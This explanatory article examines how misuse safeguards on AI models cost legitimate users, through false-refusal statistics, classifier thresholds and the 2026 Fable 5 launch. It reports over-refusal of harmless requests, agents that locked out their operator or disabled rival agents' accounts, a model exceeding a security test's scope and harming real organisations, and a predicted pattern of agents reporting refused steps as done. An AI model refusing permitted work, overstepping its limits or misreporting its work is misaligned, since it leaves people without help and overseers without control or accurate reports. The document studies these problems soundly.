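# When Making an AI Model Harder to Misuse Makes It Less Useful to Its Owner

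## What counts as a safeguard costing a model's owner

Large AI models answer technical questions, write software and help plan laboratory work. They can also help someone prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so developers, governments and chip makers add safeguards, which are measures meant to make misuse harder. Some safeguards also restrict people who have every right to use the model. A virologist may get no answer to a question about her own vaccine project, and a company may have to renew a licence to keep running chips it has bought.

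*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. It defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents, and acknowledges that people will disagree about what is harmful. "Attacker" is a narrower term for someone who wants to use a model to cause serious harm. A teenager who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem may be breaking the developer's rules but is not an attacker.

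### Who the owner is

An owner is anyone entitled to use a model or a chip, which includes people whose interests can conflict. The developer trained the model and decides how to offer it. A paying customer uses it over the internet without holding a copy. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets their own copy of its trained parameters (the "weights"), which the developer has published for anyone to run on their own machines. A chip buyer owns the hardware, whatever model runs on it.

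A loss to one of these parties can be a gain to another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This hurt biologists, but programmers got the model sooner and Anthropic could start selling it.

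A safeguard can also make a model less useful without refusing a request. At the same launch, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. It wants to use the records to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that its filters wrongly flag. Because of this, a law firm that uses the model gives up some confidentiality, and a chemist at another company may get a more accurate filter.

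According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models. A safeguard may therefore barely affect how useful a model is to someone who downloads the weights and has the skill to remove it, while making the model much less useful to an ordinary customer. Saying that a safeguard makes a model less useful to its owner means little without specifying which owner.

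### Why harmless and harmful requests look alike

Knowledge or a task is dual-use if it serves both protection and attack, or both medicine and weapons. According to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, the dilemma is that the same work can have both good and bad applications, and it is not always clear how to prevent the bad ones without losing the good ones.

Live vaccines are the clearest example. Scientists make them by growing the wild virus through many generations in cell cultures or eggs, until it causes no serious disease but can still multiply in the body. The finished vaccine contains the whole live virus, and *Animal Cell Lines as Expression Platforms in Viral Vaccine Production* lists a return to full virulence through mutation as a very high risk of this vaccine type. Vaccine developers therefore have ordinary professional reasons to ask how a dangerous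 virus grows and what might make a weakened one dangerous again, which are also questions that a filter against biological weapons is designed to catch.

The blood pressure drug captopril has a similar history. According to *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms*, its discovery began with peptides (short protein fragments) in the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. The peptides lower blood pressure by blocking an enzyme that helps to narrow blood vessels, an effect that harms the snake's prey but can treat hypertension. Chemists then designed captopril as a miniature version of a venom peptide because, as *Venom peptides* explains, the original was expensive to isolate and patients could not take it by mouth. Regulators approved captopril in 1981 as the first drug of its class. The drug itself worries nobody, but a request to explain which part of a venom makes human blood pressure collapse,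 and how, looks suspicious to anyone who cannot see that it came from a drug laboratory.

Missing context is also a problem in computer security. Anderljung and Hazell give the example "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?", a question that could come from an attacker or from someone whose job is to keep attackers out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that refusing cyber-related requests too aggressively can hamper defenders.

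### Six kinds of safeguard

- A trained refusal is a disposition that the developer builds into the model itself, so that it declines certain requests.
- A filter is a separate check on what goes in or comes out, usually by a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags whatever it judges dangerous.
- A fallback hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
- An access programme gives approved people or organisations a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets.
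- Removal of capability makes the model itself worse at dangerous tasks, for instance because the developer left data on pathogens out of its training.
- A chip lock sits in the hardware and stops or slows a chip that lacks a valid licence or is in the wrong place.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, draws the boundary differently and counts only technical measures by model developers. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides these into system safeguards, which limit what someone with access can get out of a model; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people away from it altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. This scheme suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a developer's defences hold, but it leaves out locks that chip makers install, even though a chip buyer can lose as much from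 a safeguard as any other customer.

Developers often combine several kinds of safeguard. Claude Fable 5 launched with classifiers, a fallback and an access programme, so a user who gets a poor answer may struggle to tell which one caused it.

### The four outcomes of a check

A check that sorts requests into harmful and harmless can miss a harmful request, which is called a false negative, or refuse a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Anderljung and Hazell report a false positive from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

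How often each outcome occurs depends on the quality of the check, and also on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (The figures are invented.)

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

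The classifier blocks about 5,095 requests, about 98% of them from legitimate users, yet it lets through 199 of every 200 harmless requests. Both figures are correct, but a developer will naturally cite the second and an annoyed customer the first.

This tends to surprise people because they judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the thing it detects is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that never misses can raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms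 are real. Axelsson expected that a security officer facing such odds would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Even if the invented classifier caught all 100 harmful requests instead of 95, about 98% of its blocks would still be mistakes. If it still caught 95 but its false-positive rate fell tenfold, to 0.05%, about 84% of its blocks would be mistakes. To bring that share down to half, it could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

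Laboratory tests can hide this because testers often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, corrects for this by recalculating the share of flags that are correct when 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. In the invented case, 0.01% of messages are harmful.

An average also hides which users the false positives affect. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests concern virology, and half of the 5,000 mistaken blocks are among them. Virologists then lose a quarter of their requests, while the overall rate stays at 0.5%. This is a good reason to break the figures down. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report performance by category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on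 benign prompts.

The invented classifier may still be worth using, because a wrongful block might delay a student by ten minutes, while a harmful request that gets through might contribute to an epidemic. Anderljung and Hazell compare such harms and benefits using two ratios. Their value ratio is the total harm of misuses divided by the total benefit of legitimate uses. Their targetedness ratio reflects how much more likely the safeguard is to affect a misuse than a legitimate use, and how much it reduces the misuse's harm compared with the legitimate use's value. (Their prose inverts this second ratio, but their formula is correct.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, it favours the safeguard.

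For the invented classifier, the counts and error rates give

(100 ÷ 999,900) × (95% ÷ 0.5%) ≈ 0.019

If blocking a harmful request prevents all of its harm and blocking a harmless one removes all of its value, the classifier breaks even when the average harmful request does about 53 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good. Misuse involving weapons that could kill thousands would easily exceed that ratio, but spam may well fall short of it.

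Assuming that a block prevents all the harm is generous, though. A block prevents harm only to the extent that the model would have given the attacker uplift, meaning ability beyond what other available tools provide. If a search engine would have supplied nine tenths of the same help, the bar rises to about 530. A fallback lowers the bar, because a user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses only part of the value.

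### Three tests for a genuine case

Plenty of things make an AI model less useful to the person who pays for it. To count as a safeguard costing an owner, a case should meet three conditions:

1. Someone added a safeguard or tightened one.
2. The purpose was to hinder attackers.
3. There is a documented loss to a legitimate user, measured against some comparison.

Finding a good comparison is usually the hard part. A complaint that a model "won't help with biology any more" shows that a user is annoyed, but it is little evidence of what the model would have done without the safeguard. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without the safeguard. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allow this, since Anthropic describes them as one underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for approved users of Mythos 5. Measurements before and after a change are nearly as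 good, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Comparing different companies' models gives weaker evidence, because they differ in much besides their safeguards.

Sometimes the developer admits the loss. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Such an admission is good evidence that the safeguard makes the model less useful, since a company has little reason to invent a loss. Measuring the size of the loss would require the rates at which benign requests were flagged before and after the change.

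A safeguard's purpose can also be unclear. Fable 5 also has a classifier against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it worries that copies could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards. That is a concern about misuse, but stopping copies also protects the company's business, and a competitor who wants a cheaper product is not an attacker. A customer whose request is flagged by mistake loses the same amount of usefulness whichever purpose the classifier serves. Such a case counts tentatively, based on its stated purpose.

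The conditions exclude two common cases that resemble the effect of a safeguard. One is a model that is simply weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. A security engineer would find that system disappointing, but the result doesn't suggest that anyone had deliberately limited it. A model whose developer deliberately removed a capability can look identical from the outside. Telling the two apart requires either the developer's account of what it left out of training or a version of the model trained with it included.

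A price rise does not count as a loss caused by a safeguard if the reason for it is limited capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until June 22 and would have to buy usage credits from the next day. This was a real loss to paying customers, but Anthropic made the change because it expected high demand that it could not easily predict. It planned to put the model back into its subscriptions once it had enough computing power. The charge also did nothing to separate attackers from other users, since attackers could buy credits too.

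## Harmless requests that trained models refuse

Developers usually train a model to refuse after it can hold a conversation. They collect requests that it should decline, such as one for help making a bomb, and have people or other models score its answers, with refusals scoring well. They then adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The model learns from training examples, not from a definition of harm. If nearly every training request containing the word "exploit" calls for a refusal, the model can score well by refusing any request with that word, whatever the person wants. Training corrects this only if it also includes harmless requests containing the word and penalises the model for refusing them.

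Developers need a model to refuse requests similar to the ones it was trained to refuse, since otherwise an attacker would only have to reword one. Many of a security engineer's harmless questions are also similar to those requests, so the model may refuse them too.

### Questions that only sound dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless handwritten prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can look unsafe. Some use words with two meanings, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Others ask for definitions or ask about historical events. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

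Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and another 21.6% in part when it ran with Meta's own system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). Without the system prompt, it refused 14% outright. Röttger and colleagues attribute the problem to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to react to particular words more than to what the user is asking.

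A test of 250 prompts is small, and developers can train on it once it is public. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had one language model write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite them into requests that merely sound harmful. A panel of other models removed any that still looked dangerous. The resulting set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that leading models tended to refuse. They added 600 truly harmful prompts as a control.

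Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. (A value of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both refusal rates.) This doesn't prove that a model has to refuse more harmless prompts in order to refuse more harmful ones, but in 2024 few developers had avoided that tradeoff. Cui and colleagues picked the prompts in the hard subset because models refused them, so a 50% refusal rate there would not mean that a model refuses half of anyone's ordinary questions.

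Both tests consist of short, isolated questions that nobody urgently needed answered.

### Defenders in a hacking competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the organisers sanction this activity, the researchers counted every refusal as false. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each a single request and its answer, and found 291 refusals.

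| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
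| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

All three models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what a defender would encounter at the end of 2026. The gap between Claude and Llama is also weak evidence about safety training, as is any comparison between companies.

Requests containing one of 11 listed attack words were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. The two groups contain different requests from the competition, not matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from what the students were asking for, though Campbell and colleagues call the groups semantically equivalent.

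The listed words also account for few of the refusals, so the model was not simply matching bad words. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 conversations contained a listed word, and that roughly 255 of the 291 refusals came in conversations without one.

Campbell and colleagues trained small predictors to guess which requests a model would refuse. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor given only the attack words and signs of authorisation scored 0.572. One given an embedding of the request, a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, scored 0.827. They conclude that the models have learned a region of meaning close to harm, and that ordinary defensive questions fall inside it. The scores are consistent with this conclusion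 but don't show what exactly marks the region's edge.

#### When users said they were authorised

The oddest result is that models refused students more often when a request included a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the blue team (the defenders). They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to refuse requests with such claims because attackers make the same claims.

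The researchers also had the signs of authorisation edited out of the requests and gave them to the models again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the published rates imply that the group contains only about 135 conversations, so the drop amounts to about eleven. A model can also answer the same request differently on a second try, and the paper reports no rerun of the unedited versions. In the one example the paper prints, the editing also changed other wording.

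The definition of authorisation is also loose. The researchers' keyword list includes "our network" and "pentest", short for penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Someone who mentions a pentest isn't necessarily claiming to have permission, and the word itself sounds like an attack.

The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation. The other rates imply that this group contained about ten conversations, so the figure deserves very little weight. The broader finding, that stating your authorisation did not reduce refusals, seems solid enough for these models.

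A model would be sensible to ignore a user's claim to be on the blue team, because it can't check the claim, and if the claim were enough to unlock an answer, attackers would make it too. A model that becomes less helpful after such a claim is harder to defend, since honest users are then worse off for giving context.

#### How refusals were counted

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searches answers for set phrases. Three of them also read 200 of the answers and found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. They therefore describe their rates as upper bounds but say the patterns still hold.

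The patterns may be less accurate than this suggests. They count an answer as a refusal if it contains phrases such as "could be used for" or "potentially malicious", which may well appear in a good explanation of a piece of malware. Such errors would be concentrated in malware analysis and in requests about payloads and exploits, so they would exaggerate the contrasts that the study is known for. A recount by human readers, split by vocabulary and task, would settle whether this happened.

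#### How far a competition resembles ordinary work

The 12.2% average refusal rate was measured while the students were under constant attack by professionals. A company's security team could have a much lower rate, because it may spend most of a quiet week reading logs, a task for which the study found no refusals. Some of the students' requests would also make a careful human hesitate. One student, training for a competition try-out, wanted a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. That purpose is legitimate, but the request contains no proof of it.

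In other ways, refusals could cause more trouble in real work. A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues predict that an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, may fail at the refused step and still report the task as complete, but they did not test any agents.

According to the newsletter article *When the tool does exactly what you asked*, commercial AI tools refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, analyse an attack on its own systems. The analysis involved giving the tools real attack commands and malicious code. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether the models themselves refused or separate filters blocked the requests. Still, it shows that a defender can lose help during a real incident.

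### Security instructions and stacked safeguards

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can write the system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the system prompt to protect coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. It gave the agent up to 10,000 characters of security instructions before each session.

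They used a language model to help write the instructions in two ways. Proactive instructions are based on known attacks and name specific warning signs, such as a certain command or file path. Reactive instructions are based on recordings of an unprotected agent complying with harmful requests, and describe harmful intent in broader terms.

To see how this affected legitimate users, Wu and colleagues gave six models the descriptions of 731 harmless programming tasks and counted refusals on safety grounds. With proactive instructions, the models refused an average of between 0.11% and 0.14% of the tasks, or about one in 731. The highest rate in any single case was 0.68%, or about five tasks.

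Reactive instructions usually caused almost as few refusals of harmless tasks as proactive ones, but occasionally caused far more. With one combination of model and reactive instructions, the model refused 16.3% of the tasks, or about 119, compared with two under the proactive instructions for the same group of threats. The paper's explanation is that harmless programming rarely contains the specific commands that proactive rules name, but often shows the broader signs of harm that reactive rules describe. Broad descriptions of harm in a system prompt therefore led to needless refusals, much as they seem to in training.

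Losses for security engineers may be larger than the low averages, because the study's tasks were general software engineering. The study measured refusals but not whether the agent finished the work.

That second gap matters because a model can fail at a task without refusing it. Under one set of security instructions, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of malicious requests to run harmful commands, but just 7.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with about two thirds when it had no such instructions. Security instructions might also make agents fail at harmless tasks, and a count of refusals would miss those failures.

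In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied the effects of stacking seven safeguards around one model. These included a separate model that judges prompts and answers, a filter for statistically odd text, and a system prompt that primes the model to refuse. The main model was Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model weakly trained to refuse.

On a set of harmless prompts that the benchmark pairs with harmful ones, the false refusal rate ranged from 8% to 39%, depending on the safeguard. The priming prompt made the model refuse more often without measurably reducing successful attacks.

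Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from tests of individual safeguards that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. One likely reason is that the safeguards run in sequence, so one that alters a prompt changes the input to the next. A developer who tests each layer separately and adds up the results could therefore badly underestimate how many of its customers' harmless requests the combined safeguards will refuse.

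The study also casts doubt on the practice of tuning a safeguard on one collection of harmless text. The researchers set every adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but the safeguards blocked other harmless collections at different rates. One safeguard, which reads the model's internal activity at an early stage, was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, apparently because it was responding to the kind of text.

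These figures come from an old and deliberately weak model, and a commercial product in 2026 is unlikely to refuse 83% of harmless requests. The finding that false refusals have to be measured on the whole stack probably still applies.

### Agents that locked out their operator

In all of these cases, the worst outcome for the user is getting no help. A report from November 2026 describes a more serious case, in which a group of AI agents locked a user out of the user's own system. The user was a cofounder of simeon_c, a writer on the forum LessWrong, and simeon_c blamed the behaviour on training against misuse.

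simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, argues as follows. Developers train models to hold out against persistent and sophisticated attempts to talk them into forbidden tasks, to a degree that no human could match. Such resistance can't stay confined to a narrow set of requests. It leaves the model "paranoid" about anything near the forbidden subject, so that it may come to treat its own user as an enemy. On this view the lockout was a side effect of the safeguards, and simeon_c would remove most of those against cyberattacks, including the ones built into the model.

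Everything in the post beyond the lockout itself is interpretation. The post gives little detail about what the agents had been asked to do or what they did before the lockout, and it doesn't compare them with any other model. simeon_c says the explanation came two days after the incident. It may still be right, but at least two other explanations fit just as well.

Groups of agents can turn hostile even when their task is harmless and involves no forbidden subject. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents on one computer system to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and were fighting. TechRadar's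 *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* adds that they disabled one another's accounts, which is similar to locking out a person.

The other explanation is that a model may do almost anything to finish its task. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off at the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

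This counts against the idea that deployed safeguards cause models to misbehave around hacking, since here the models misbehaved with those safeguards off. But it doesn't refute simeon_c's argument, which is mainly about what training against misuse does to the model itself. Any such changes may remain when the safeguards are switched off. The behaviour was also different, since Mythos 5 pursued its task too far, while the agents in the lockout worked against the person they were meant to serve.

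simeon_c also points out that recent incidents cluster around cybersecurity. There is a duller reason for that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, and all four happened in security tests from the same outside partner. The tests told the model that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model with orders to break into something and an accidental route to real targets has an opportunity that a model summarising contracts lacks.

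The post proposes experiments that could settle the question. One would use a series of prompts ranging from unrelated to hacking to closely related, and measure how often the model acts against its user at each step. simeon_c predicts a steep rise. Another would repeat this with models that have weaker or stronger safeguards, both trained and external. If models with little misuse training lock out their users just as often, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Until someone runs these tests, one poorly documented incident is weak grounds for removing safeguards.

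One remedy works whichever explanation is right. hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, lists the lockout alongside cases in which agents left notes to stop other agents from completing a task. hadad doesn't object to refusals themselves, but argues that the agent should stop, tell the user, and leave any further step, such as banning an account, to the company that provides the agent. A developer could train for that without making the model more willing to help an attacker.

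### Judging the answer instead of the request

The most developed approach to reducing false refusals changes what training rewards. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to decline, so the model has to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, bases the reward on the answer instead. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets little reward however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets little because it doesn't help.

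Suppose someone asks how a type of malware survives a restart. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code for an attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation and how to detect it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The model does best with the third answer whether the user is a defender or an attacker, so it no longer has to guess which one the user is. This suits dual-use questions, where that guess is least reliable.

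OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests. It also ran controlled experiments in which the training method was the main difference. In both comparisons, the models trained with the new method gave more helpful answers. Their answers were also safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and their remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. They suggest that OR-Bench found a link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones partly because of how developers trained models at the time.

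It is less clear whether the method helps working defenders. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in the competition study, came out before OpenAI adopted the method, so its refusal rates aren't evidence for or against the method. Some defenders also need the very information the method withholds. An engineer who has to know exactly what a piece of malware did to a server can't do much with a general explanation, but a test that only looks for refusals would count that explanation as an answer.

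Agents are harder still, because they act, and a command often has no safe part. Wu and colleagues begin every set of their security instructions with an order to refuse a harmful request entirely and never rewrite it into a safe version. They reason that even a cleaned-up version of a destructive command can demonstrate a dangerous ability. OpenAI's method, by contrast, rewards a model for finding the safe part of a request.

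## Filters set to block harmless requests on purpose

A developer may deliberately set a filter to block some harmless requests, though it would usually regard a trained model's refusal of the same requests as an error. The classifier inside the filter gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic openly sets that point low enough to block many requests that it considers probably harmless.

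### How a threshold works

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 by how dangerous they look, and the AI's developer blocks any that score at or above a threshold. A harmless request can score higher than a harmful one, as when a vaccine researcher asks a blunt question about a virus and an attacker words theirs carefully. The invented figures below show what happens to 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests as the developer lowers the threshold.

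| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 450 more harmless ones, or about 23 for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks 500 more harmless ones for each of those nine.

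Whether that price is worth paying depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering it if it is, and V the value lost by blocking it if it isn't. Blocking does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

or, rearranged, when p is above V ÷ (V + H). If H is ten times V, the developer should block any request with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. If H is 10,000 times V, the bar drops to about 0.01%, and the developer should block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Nobody knows H with any precision, and a classifier's score isn't necessarily a true probability. But a developer who believes that its model could contribute to an epidemic will put the threshold well inside harmless territory, and that follows from the arithmetic.

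Another reason to set the threshold low is that attackers can disguise a request to lower its score. A small drop is enough to get past a filter that starts blocking exactly where danger starts, but a filter with a much lower threshold may still catch the request. Anthropic deliberately blocks a range of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It argues that many jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) only get users answers to requests within this margin, and that those answers are very unlikely to do harm.

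A developer can reduce false refusals by raising the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. It can also train a better classifier that gives harmless requests lower scores. Suppose that retraining leaves only 1,500 harmless requests above 0.1 instead of 5,000, while 99 harmful ones still score above it. The developer can then keep the threshold at 0.1 and block 3,500 fewer harmless requests, or lower it again to catch more harmful requests while still blocking fewer harmless ones than before. Readers can't tell from a published fall in false refusals whether the classifier improved or the developer accepted more risk.

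### What earlier filters cost

Filters of this kind can add very few refusals. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. A language model turned the list into training examples, and the researchers used these to train classifiers that check both prompts and answers. On live traffic, refusals rose by about 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more in every 10,000 requests. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, which raises its running cost.

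*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported far fewer refusals and much less computation. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The refusal rate on live traffic was 0.05%, and the system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read every exchange.

Anthropic based the cyber filter for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 update to Fable 5, on this line of work. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a probe first reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the two results together determine whether the filter blocks it.

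So Anthropic knew how to build a filter with few false refusals well before Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The later losses came mainly from how much Anthropic designed the new filters to cover.

### Four categories of cyber request

Anthropic has described its margin most precisely for computer security. After Fable 5 returned to general use in July 2026, Anthropic published a scheme that sorts security requests into four categories.

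| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can restrict it to people it trusts |
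| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and extends into the benign one, where Anthropic attributes any blocks mostly to the margin. For Fable 5, a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked.

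The classifier is meant to block some legitimate users. A penetration tester with a signed contract does work that the scheme puts in the high-risk category, so even a perfect classifier with no margin would block her. Anthropic acknowledges that her work differs from a criminal's only in who is doing it and with whose permission, which a filter that reads text can't establish. The prohibited category also includes techniques for evading security software and moving data off a system. Anthropic says defenders regularly use both, but it blocks them because real attackers use them so often.

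The scheme is still more permissive than some models have been in practice. It classes malware analysis as benign, whereas the models Campbell and colleagues studied refused about a third of requests for it.

Finding flaws in software appears in both dual-use categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. This makes sense as policy, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that any free model could find. But the distinction is hard for a classifier to apply, because even the programmer who asks a model to check a file doesn't know in advance how obscure its flaws will be.

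The boundary also depends on what other companies sell. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021, and assumes that no other tool could find it that December. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would therefore have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, work that Fable 5's filter blocks should become allowable as rival models catch up.

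### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

#### The launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened to most requests about biology and chemistry, which is compatible with the low average if few sessions involve either subject.

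Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. The company said it began blocking more because it worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at real laboratory problems.

Its example was a test with adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of designing a pathogen. But the skill that helps a gene therapist could also help someone design a dangerous virus, however the question is worded.

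Complaints began at once. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that the filter had diverted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later published scheme classes incident response as benign, so at least some of these diversions were mistakes by the company's own standard. Lee gave no count, so his account is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it does show that the filter affected people whose whole job is defence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model.

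#### A stricter filter in July

The filter for programmers soon became stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of this and imposed export controls, Anthropic withdrew the model for about two and a half weeks. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding.

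The new classifier seems to have inconvenienced legitimate users for very little gain in safety. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. The company described what the technique had unlocked as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The classifier therefore strengthened the block on requests that Anthropic already considered unlikely to be dangerous, and it also blocked ordinary programming requests.

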